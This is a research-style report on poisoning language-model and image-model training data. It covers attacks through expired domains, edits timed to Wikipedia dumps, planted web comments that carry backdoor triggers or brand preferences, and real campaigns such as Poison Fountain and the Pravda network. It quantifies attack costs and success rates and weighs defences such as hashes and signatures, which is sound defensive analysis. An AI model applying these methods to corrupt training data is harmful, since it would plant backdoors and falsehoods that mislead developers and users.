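The owner of a domain can replace an image but not its caption, which is part of the fixed list. In earlier attacks on image models, the attacker could write both, and the datasets had about three million images. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested whether poisoning still worked on LAION-400M with its original captions.

The attacker can't change the captions, but can work around this by choosing which images to replace. To make a model mistake a certain picture for an apple, the attacker finds captions that mention apples and serves that picture at the address of every image paired with them. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of the dataset. In each of two experiments, they used only domains with a total price of at most $1,000, and they replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset.

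In one experiment, they tried to make a model that matches images to text misclassify ten pictures, and succeeded with six. In the other, they tried to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe, and succeeded with nine.

Training such a model is expensive, so Carlini and colleagues put all 20 attacks into a single model. Each attack had only 1,000 images aimed at its own target, but the model may have seen as many as 20,000 replaced images in total, about 0.005% of the data. They didn't test whether each attack would have worked equally well alone.

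A budget of 0.01% had been a common benchmark for poisoning this kind of model. On LAION-400M, that is about 41 times as many images as each of these attacks used. As with the 250 poisoned documents, expressing the budget as a share of the dataset makes the attack look harder than it was. But an attacker can't use every image that is for sale. Carlini and colleagues chose categories that appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, and someone with a rarer target might not find enough suitable captions at any price.

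### A search for past attacks

The attack takes little skill and had been possible for years, so Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already done it. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original images for CC3M and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain fitted the pattern of an attack, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files produced two more candidates, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse, then renewed it and re-encoded the images.

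LAION-400M was harder to search for malicious changes. Carlini and colleagues compared copies from April and August 2022 with numerical summaries of the 2021 images. By their strict measure, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, both more than 40% of the dataset. The small increase suggests that many of the differences came from image processing rather than new content. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

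This is good evidence against a large, obvious attack on either dataset before the search, but much weaker evidence against a small one. A thousand replaced images would be easy to miss among 183 million changed ones, and the CC3M search left out every domain with ten images or fewer.

### What criminals pay for expired domains

The $60 estimate is for an attacker who buys a handful of unwanted names. Criminals already buy expired domains on a much larger scale for other purposes. The network-security company Infoblox estimates in *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026) that a group it calls Sable Squirrel has spent more than $7 million on expired domains. The group runs illegal sports streams, promotes online gambling and controls malware.

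Infoblox extrapolated the $7 million figure from about 160 domains with known prices, which had cost more than $430,000 in total. At their average price of about $2,700, $7 million would buy around 2,600 domains. The estimate could be far off if the domains with known prices were unusually expensive.

The group controls more than 10,000 domains, but not all of them had expired. Infoblox describes a mix of expired domains and cheap new ones that resemble the group's streaming brands, whereas ITPro's *Expired domains are a goldmine for hackers* reported that the $7 million had bought over 10,000 expired domains.

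Sable Squirrel pays for old domains that bring visitors, links from other websites and a history that security software may trust. Other buyers want these things too, but an attacker who wants to poison an image list needs none of them. In 2022, So, Miramirkhani and colleagues argued that some expired domains are valuable for an attack but have little resale value, so an attacker can register them without bidding at auction. An abandoned website with no visitors but thousands of photographs on the list would be a good example. This probably explains why Carlini and colleagues could find useful domains for a few dollars when Sable Squirrel paid thousands.

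Infoblox found no sign that the group wanted to influence AI training. The group's spending shows that a criminal organisation can finance and manage thousands of domains when they bring in gambling income, but poisoning a dataset has no comparable source of income. The number of domains matters for certificates that guarantee robustness against a set number of hostile websites. In the earlier example, a unanimous vote of 501 models could withstand 250 hostile websites, and this group controls 40 times as many.

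Domains also change owners often. Infoblox's *Drop Something?* (2026) reports about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. That rate amounts to about 24 million a year. Infoblox counts a re-registration when a name it has seen before reappears with a new creation date. This method misses domains sold before the registry deletes them, because they keep their old date, and it can't detect re-registrations at the many national registries that don't publish creation dates.

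Most of these purchases may be harmless. The buyers include investors, businesses and security researchers as well as criminals, and Infoblox couldn't reliably determine what happened to most of the domains. But by the time a developer downloads an old list, many of the websites on it probably belong to someone else.

### Hash checks stop the attack but discard good images

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to make a different image with the same code. If a dataset's makers publish a hash beside each address, the user's software can recalculate the hash after downloading each image and discard any image that doesn't match.

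Carlini and colleagues proposed this to the makers of all ten datasets, and six now provide hashes. They also added an option to check hashes in img2dataset, a program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Security agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand give the same advice in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They consider split-view poisoning a viable threat from attackers with few resources, and also recommend that dataset makers periodically download their own lists again and remove or review anything that has changed.

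| Dataset | Check on the images |
|---|---|
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M | Cryptographic hashes, added after Carlini and colleagues' warning |
| Re-LAION-5B, the 2024 replacement for LAION-5B | Cryptographic hashes from early 2023 |
| CommonPool | Cryptographic hashes |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes |
| MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb, OBELISC | None when Carlini and colleagues checked |

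The drawback of hash checks is that they also reject images that websites changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing them or saving them in a new format. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who required a match would have lost the other 1.8 million images that were still online, even though the search for past attacks had found only one suspicious domain in the dataset. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's makers left the check optional because many people preferred a more accurate model to a more secure one.

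Perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes an image, would keep more of the data. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash, so these hashes provide little security.

Publishing hashes protects a dataset only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had cryptographic hashes before Carlini and colleagues' study. For each dataset, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could verify the hashes.

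A hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash. LAION (2024) says it calculated hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues' work, and kept them for Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion links. The underlying web data went up to September 2022. If LAION calculated any of the hashes from fresh downloads, an attacker who had replaced those images in the meantime would have valid hashes for the poisoned versions. Dataset makers can avoid this by calculating hashes when they first collect the images.

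LAION later also compared the codes and the web addresses against lists of known child sexual abuse material, which let it identify and remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them.

Developers could also discard an image only if its domain's creation date is later than the list's. This would waste less data than checking hashes, because it would keep images that the original owner had resized. But it would offer weaker protection, because it would miss hacked websites, domains sold before deletion and national domains without published creation dates. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects malicious re-registered domains in companies' network traffic, and dataset users might be able to adapt the idea.

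### Most alignment text is harder to change afterwards

Carlini and colleagues' prices are for expired domains in datasets that give users a list of image URLs to download. Most alignment data is text, and its makers usually distribute the text itself rather than links to it. Instruction and preference datasets, for example, usually come as files containing the prompts and answers. Common Crawl stores a copy of every page it collects, so someone who buys an expired domain today can't change earlier archives. Wikipedia's snapshots are also fixed, but an attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot is taken.

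The closest cases to a chatbot's training data are MMC4-FF and OBELISC, which combine web text with images to train models that handle both. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 35,000 of OBELISC's images but not the text around them. Carlini and colleagues tested whether replaced images could mislead a classifier, which falls far short of showing that they could change how a chatbot treats its users. No one appears to have counted the expired domains in the image-and-text datasets used in SFT or preference training.

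The exposure of such a dataset would depend on which domains host its images. LAION's *News & releases* lists LAION-DISCO-12M, a set of 12 million links that are all on YouTube's domain, which its owner is very unlikely to let expire.

For text, the buyer of an expired domain can still publish new pages and wait for the next crawl. Hashes can't prevent this, because crawlers are meant to collect new text, which has no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting information only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need more domains, but this rule would also remove accurate information that few websites mention.

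The Olmo 3 figures give a very rough idea of the cost. Filtering and duplicate removal left about 4% of the crawled documents. If an attacker's pages survived at that rate, getting 250 of them into the corpus would take about 6,500 crawled pages. At Common Crawl's average of 65 pages per domain, the attacker would need about 100 domains, which would cost about $1,000 a year at $10 each.

The real cost could be much higher or lower. Many of the documents the Olmo team removed were repeated copies from different months, so an original page might have a better chance than 4%. But the final training mix used fewer than half of the remaining documents, and a crawler might visit only a few pages on an obscure website. The calculation also works for new domain names. An expired domain might attract more crawler visits through its old links, but how much this would help is unknown.

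The threat from a changed download is much easier to remove for instruction and preference files. The NSA and its partners recommend digital signatures for data used in fine-tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Like a hash, a signature reveals any later change to the file, and it also identifies who approved it. The contents of a finished dataset shouldn't change, so the check discards no useful data. But it does not protect against bad examples that were already in the file, such as a preference pair that a dishonest annotator flipped.

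## How much can be inserted through timed edits and open comment forms?

The buyer of an expired domain controls its pages for as long as the registration lasts. An attacker can also write on websites that other people own, such as an encyclopedia that anyone can edit or a blog with a comment section. This requires no purchase, but moderators may delete the text before anyone copies it into a dataset.

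### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. It makes up a far smaller part of newer datasets, but developers still value it for its quality.

Volunteers revert most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time would rarely be on the page when someone copied it. But Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and instead publishes complete copies, called dumps. Carlini and colleagues realised that this can make the moment of copying predictable. When they studied the system in 2022, English Wikipedia made dumps on the 1st and 20th of each month. The start times were public, and several programs copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, taking nearly a day in total. An attacker could estimate when a program would reach a particular article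 and edit it just beforehand. The dump would permanently keep the bad version, even if a volunteer reverted the edit ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

The success of a timed edit depends on how precisely the attacker can time it and how long it lasts. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the copying time to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for uncertainty about the true time, they estimated that an attacker could get within an hour of it on average. To measure how long bad edits last, they examined 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, using editors' comments to identify reverts. About half of the reverts came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour, and the average time was 2.5 hours. The researchers made no edits themselves.

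An edit fails if it comes too late for the dump, or so early that someone reverts it first. The share of edits that succeed is the average, over all articles, of

(1 − probability of a revert before copying) × (1 if the edit is in time, 0 if it is late).

Where they were uncertain, Carlini and colleagues assumed the case less favorable to the attacker. They counted an edit as in time only if it came before the earliest moment a program could have copied the article, and they counted it as removed if it was reverted before the latest such moment. With the best choice of timing, 6.5% of edits would end up in the dump.

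Carlini and colleagues also express this result as the ability to poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, but that would require a timed edit to each of its more than six million articles in about a day. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the IP addresses of vandals, and they expect such measures to prevent anything on this scale. The 6.5% figure is therefore an upper limit for the encyclopedia as a whole, though an attacker who targets a single article may have a better chance than that, because they can repeat the edit after a revert.

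An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,850 edits (250/0.065). They would all have to target the same dump, since reverted edits will be missing from the next one. The estimate assumes that Wikipedia's volunteers revert at their usual speed, but thousands of bad edits in a day might well put them on alert.

Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for about 4.3 million of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's final mix. Poisoning 6.5% of them would put the ceiling at about 277,000 documents, which is more than a thousand times the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor but only 0.007% of the mix. A defence that tolerated a 0.1% share would cover an attack about 14 times this size.

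Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other Wikipedia languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable than English. Success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Copying times are easier to predict for smaller Wikipedias because they take less time to copy and change less between dumps. The lowest figures may understate the risk, because the method uses recent edits to work out when copying happened, and its estimates become very conservative where edits are rare, as on the Slovak and Slovenian Wikipedias. Edit limits and bans also make all of these figures upper bounds. However, developers who train models in these languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia, so a given share of poisoned articles would matter more to them.

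### Random order and a day's delay

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect the Wikipedia dumps. One is to copy the articles in random order over a full day, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a particular article would be copied. If a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average, it is on the page for about a tenth of the day, and they calculate that 89.5% of targeted articles would be copied without the bad edit.

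Copying pages in random order would leave about 10% of bad edits in the dump. This figure isn't comparable with the 6.5% for no defence, because the 6.5% treats every doubtful case as a failure for the attacker, while the 10% is an average raised by a few long-lived edits. A bad edit that lasts five minutes would have only about one chance in 290 of being on the page at a random moment in the day. An attacker who knew the copying time to the minute could get most edits into a fixed-order dump, but better predictions wouldn't help against a random one. The protection would be weaker if the attacker used many accounts to restore each edit after a revert.

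The other proposal is to copy the articles, wait, and then apply any corrections made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%, so one-fifth as many would remain. Only corrections from trusted editors would be applied, because an attacker might otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted. An edit that looks like an improvement, or that sits on an article nobody watches, may never appear in the statistics and could outlast any waiting period. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators. A day's delay would still restrict what an attacker can write, because gibberish can survive for a few minutes before a dump but is unlikely to last a day on an article that people read.

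### How Wikimedia makes its dumps now

Wikimedia acknowledged the problem when Carlini and colleagues reported it, and has since rebuilt the system, mainly to make the dumps simpler and more reliable. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the Wikimedia Foundation's public engineering log, records a January 2026 decision to publish new exports alongside the old dumps. Both now come out monthly because the engineers dropped the mid-month run. Attackers have half as many dumps to target, but each one remains the latest version for longer.

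According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, the new exports start on the 1st of the month and read from stored tables rather than visiting live articles one by one. English Wikipedia's full history took about 26 hours to export in one complete run. The table of current articles is itself a copy, designed to refresh once a day, according to the Foundation's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. The 6.5% estimate relies on an article-by-article timetable that doesn't describe these files, and nobody appears to have published a new estimate for them.

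The export date is still predictable, however, and the engineering entries mention neither a random order nor a holding period. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* describes daily and monthly checks of the stored data against Wikipedia's own database. These checks look for revisions that are missing or don't match, so an accurate copy of a vandalised article would pass.

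The old timetable may not be obsolete either. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page labels the old text dumps as deprecated and directs users to the new exports, but an engineer said in the January entry that there was no plan to remove pages-articles, an old file that contains the articles without their discussion pages. Training sets have often started from this file, so the 2022 analysis may still apply to developers who use it.

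Some developers don't use the dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also supplies the latest version of individual articles on request and a live stream of every change, including bad edits. An attacker can't easily predict when a company will request an article, but the company gets whatever version is on the page at that moment.

Developers could add the delay themselves using Wikimedia's full-history export, which contains every public version of an article and the time it appeared. For each article, software could select the newest version that had stood for at least a day. The text would be slightly older but, on Carlini and colleagues' figures, would contain about a fifth of the vandalism that a five-minute delay would let through.

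### From a comment to a training document

Wikipedia is a single site with many volunteers watching it. Elsewhere on the web, many blogs and news sites let strangers add comments, and influence campaigns already use automated accounts to post in bulk. Graf and colleagues measured how much of this text could reach a training set, using a method they call HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

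P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters).

Each probability applies only to pages that made it through the stage before.

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the program that Olmo 3's developers used to extract each page's main text, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Finally, they applied Olmo 3's filters, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed.

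The last column of the table shows what would be left of a million crawled pages if someone had commented on every page that had comments.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
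| Page is in English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The resulting inclusion probability is about 0.13%. Removing duplicates made no difference, because deduplication compares whole documents and the planted comments were on different pages.

The filters also evaluate the page as a whole, so a 38-word comment seldom decides the outcome. Of the pages, 7.2% passed with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't improve significantly. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing better pages than by rewording comments. For example, commenting only on English pages would avoid the language filter, which removes about 60% of the pages that reach it.

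### 190,000 pages or 6,300 comments

An attacker would need to publish about 6,300 comments to get 250 documents into the corpus, since each published comment has about a 4% chance of inclusion (71.9% × 5.5%). Picking pages at random from the crawl would take about 190,000 attempts, but more than 180,000 of those pages have no comments, and a real attacker would skip them.

Graf and colleagues write that an attacker would have to poison between 100,000 and one million web pages to reach this target. That range is right for the number of pages sampled but far too high for the number of comments. For the coding-agent backdoor, counting comments instead of crawled pages likewise lowers the number from 385 million to about 12.6 million.

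Some comment sections also require an account. In a breakdown by platform, Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without one. This breakdown includes more pages with comments than the sample behind the 3.4% figure had pages in total, so the two figures can't come from the same data. Multiplying them therefore gives only a rough estimate, about 0.8%, of the share of crawled pages that accept comments from anyone.

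Websites may also block automated posts or hold comments for approval. To avoid harming the people who run and use real websites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. They warn that hidden protections against bots could make their estimate too high. The table shows how much the numbers depend on what one counts. Its last row assumes, purely for illustration, that one submitted comment in ten appears on the page.

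| What one counts | Chance of inclusion | Number needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages, using every page with comments | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| Crawled pages, using only those open without an account | 0.03% | 820,000 |
| Comments that appear on a page | 4% | 6,300 |
| Comments submitted, if one in ten appears | 0.4% | 63,000 |

Even the 4% figure doesn't account for crawl timing, because Graf and colleagues started with pages that Common Crawl had already collected. A real attacker needs the crawler to visit after the comment goes up and before a moderator removes it. They also tested only one set of filters, and a company with different filters could have a much higher or lower rate.

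It is also unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents, since no one has tested this. The documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 38 words has about 50, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much text. If the total amount of text is what matters, the attacker would need about 8,500 surviving comments and would have to publish around 215,000 to get them.

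The number of pages that accept comments limits how much an attacker can insert. If Graf and colleagues' rates hold for Common Crawl's September 2026 archive, about 74 million of its pages have comments, and 17 million of those accept them without an account. One comment on each of the 17 million would leave around 660,000 poisoned documents after filtering. The coding-agent backdoor would therefore require comments on about three-quarters of these open pages.

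Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents available for Olmo 3, and conclude that comments could affect more data. But the 0.13% is a ceiling, like the 6.5% for Wikipedia, because an attacker would have to comment on all 74 million pages to reach it. The two percentages also have different denominators, since the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after processing. Processing removes most of what a crawler collects, so comments on all 74 million pages could make up considerably more than 0.13% of what remains.

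### Fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference

To test whether such text changes a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in short exchanges that favoured one rival over another, such as Citroen over Renault, and then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. They scored each model by how often it gave the attacker's choice the higher probability. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added for the smallest and largest models.

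| Poison as a share of tokens | 65 million parameters, pretrained | After fine-tuning | 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, the largest model shifted almost four times as much as the smallest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much data, so that share came to roughly 10,000 planted exchanges, compared with 500 for the smallest. The larger shift is what one would expect if the number of planted exchanges matters more than their share, although the largest model may also have learned more from each one. At 0.1%, models of every size shifted by about the same amount, perhaps because the effect had reached its maximum.

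Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift produced by the highest dose, and the largest kept 14%. In the largest model, a hundred times more poison made almost no difference after fine-tuning. The scores are based on only 20 test pairs for each of three rivalries, so the remaining shift of two or three points could be partly chance.

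Those results come from exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", which a developer could easily filter out. Unlabelled exchanges look more like ordinary comments. They shifted the largest pretrained model's score by 18.2 points at the highest dose, but after fine-tuning the model scored 0.3 points below the clean model.

The attack seems to take a lot of work for a small effect. If each exchange were a separate comment, getting 10,000 of them through the filters would take about 260,000 published comments, for a change of 2.3 points in the fine-tuned model. That change is in the probabilities of prepared statements, and Graf and colleagues didn't measure whether users would see different answers. Someone who uses the pretrained model directly would get the full effect. The coding-agent experiments suggest that a backdoor might last longer than a preference, but Graf and colleagues didn't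 train any models with one.

### Advertisements don't reach the text

Buying adverts does not appear to be an easier way to insert text into Common Crawl, even though advertising networks sell space on a huge number of pages without asking each owner to approve each advert. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because networks fill them by running a script when a visitor opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

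Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most advert slots then filled, but 76% held their adverts in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions from Google, and the rest was stray code.

For this route, the inclusion probability p in K = pM/c is effectively zero, so an attacker gets essentially no poisoned examples however much money M they spend. An attack model that limited only spending would not capture this. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and adverts that website owners place themselves, so paying an owner to publish text may still work.

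### Rewriting removes triggers but keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column of the table divides 250 by the 4% survival rate of a published comment and by the share of planted text that survived rewriting.

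| Planted text | Survived rewriting | Published comments needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 9,700 |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% | 94,000 |
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% | 530,000 |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | 1.0% | 630,000 |

Rewriting barely hinders an attacker who wants to spread a claim. It is a much bigger obstacle to making a model produce gibberish after a trigger, the attack for which 250 documents were enough. Rewriting would raise the number of comments needed for that attack from 6,300 to over half a million. When the goal was harmful answers, the answer survived rewriting 70% of the time, but the trigger usually disappeared. That leaves harmful text without the link to a trigger that makes a backdoor hard to notice.

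The benefit of rewriting pages depends on whether the developer also trains on the originals, since that would reintroduce the poison.

Graf and colleagues also suggest that developers remove comments during text extraction, filter them separately from the rest of the page, or give less weight to pages that anyone can write on. Removing all comments would bring the inclusion probability close to zero, but the developer would lose genuine discussions. Developers can also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and checking for repetitive comments. Because the three probabilities multiply, halving any one of them doubles the number of pages an attacker has to try.

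Averages from English data may not hold for smaller languages. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could contribute a larger share of the text in a language with few web pages. A filter tuned for English would discard these pages, but a developer building a model for that language would keep them.

### Attempts are not examples

Limits on editing and posting restrict how many times an attacker can try to insert bad examples, but a certificate requires a limit on how many end up in the final dataset. Using an average inclusion probability to estimate the second number from the first can give a badly wrong answer for a particular attack.

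Suppose a defender believes that an attacker could publish at most 6,300 comments without being noticed. At a survival rate of 4%, about 250 of them should reach the corpus. If each comment survived independently of the others, the number would fall between 220 and 280 about 95% of the time. Real results would vary much more, because pages from the same website tend to pass or fail together. A small change to the text-extraction program might remove nearly all the comments from one popular platform, or let nearly all of them in.

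An attacker can also beat the average survival rate by commenting only on English pages. If those comments avoided the language filter but were otherwise removed at the same rate, almost 10% would survive, and the same 6,300 comments would produce more than 600 poisoned documents. A certificate against 300 poisoned documents would be ample for comments placed at random but would not cover this attack.

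## Has anyone poisoned training data at scale outside research?

People outside research have tried to poison training data, and some of their text has reached public datasets. But no AI developer appears to have confirmed that an outsider changed a released model by poisoning web pages or a public fine-tuning dataset.

News reports often blur the difference between an attempt to poison training data, a contaminated dataset and a changed model. Publishing corrupted text is an attempt. If the text turns up in a training set, it got past a crawler and perhaps some filters. Showing that it changed a model requires linking the model's behaviour to the text, ideally by comparing the model with a similar one trained without it.

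Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, a process called retrieval that doesn't change the model. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a page it has just read will usually stop once the page disappears or the search engine drops it. A false answer is therefore weak evidence of poisoned training data unless the testers turned search off.

### Poison Fountain and the Reddit volunteers

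Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, offers website owners an endless supply of corrupted text and code to serve to AI companies' crawlers. The stated aim on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that a source in the project told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. At the time, nobody knew how many sites would take part or how easily developers could filter out the material.

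*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) traced the output of Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in a maze of generated pages. It found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page from early 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

Filters would do little to stop Poison Fountain's code. Two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether a file looks like normal code, not whether it is correct. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text survived filtering, but a trivial formatting change raised that to 91.9%. If an attacker made this change, a defender who used the lower figure to estimate the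 inclusion probability would get a result nearly six times too low.

Zhang and colleagues measured what reached the datasets, but nobody appears to have measured an effect on a trained model. Any effect may be small so far, because the errors differ from sample to sample, whereas a backdoor needs many examples that teach the same response. Shi and colleagues found that randomly flipping labels barely affected a reward model, even at 5% of the data, which suggests that scattered errors do much less harm than coordinated ones.

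A separate Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was getting a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. The claim appears to have come from retrieval, because the summary repeated recent posts and DuckDuckGo seems to have corrected it since. There is no sign that any model learned the claim in training. Reddit told AdNews that it took no action against the community because the posts were clearly satire.

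The number of followers is also a poor measure of how much poison a community can produce. Poison Fountain's Reddit forum had received only 306 posts by mid-June 2026. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 posts about actions against AI across 25 Reddit communities, 151 of them about data poisoning. That count excludes tools that artists use to alter their images, which were far more popular.

### The Pravda network

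The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The project calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

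A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Many people took this as proof of poisoned training data. Meduza made the same claim in the headline of *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the article quotes NewsGuard as accusing the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data".

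Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, four times from each of two cities, for 416 answers in total. Twenty-one answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the site to support the claim. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

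The two explanations are compatible, since a propaganda network can deliberately publish on topics that others neglect. Lawfare describes both accidental and deliberate cases, and Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two studies don't contradict each other. Neither study shows whether anyone poisoned a model in training. The four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could all search the web, so the 5% figure is an upper limit on the combined effect of training and retrieval on those questions, and doesn't show how much came from each.

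*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked at training data more directly. It reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 English ones a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single archive of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it, and they were spread over several archives.

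The lab couldn't test whether models had learned from the network's articles. It needed a large open model without chat training, and the one it chose, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The lab instead gave the model the opening sentences of older propaganda. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word; Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the lab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl archived many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese influence operation, without their text because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load it.

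DFRLab concludes that training data has already been compromised. The RT result shows that a large model trained on state propaganda, but not that the model would repeat the article's claims when answering questions.

Larger counts of Pravda material in training data may include legitimate news. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* found almost two million documents from a list of Pravda-related domains in Common Crawl's 2024 data. But the same search found thousands from 2013, and CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* dates the start of the network's campaign to 2022. About two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and both countries have legitimate newspapers called Pravda. On closer analysis, Brandizzi classified only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

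At least one developer has acted on the threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that its developers removed the network's domains and outlets under EU sanctions from their training data. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before.

### State media changed a model in an experiment

The best evidence that propaganda can influence models through training comes from text that was probably not meant for them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, a public training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate was 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12%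 of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the text.

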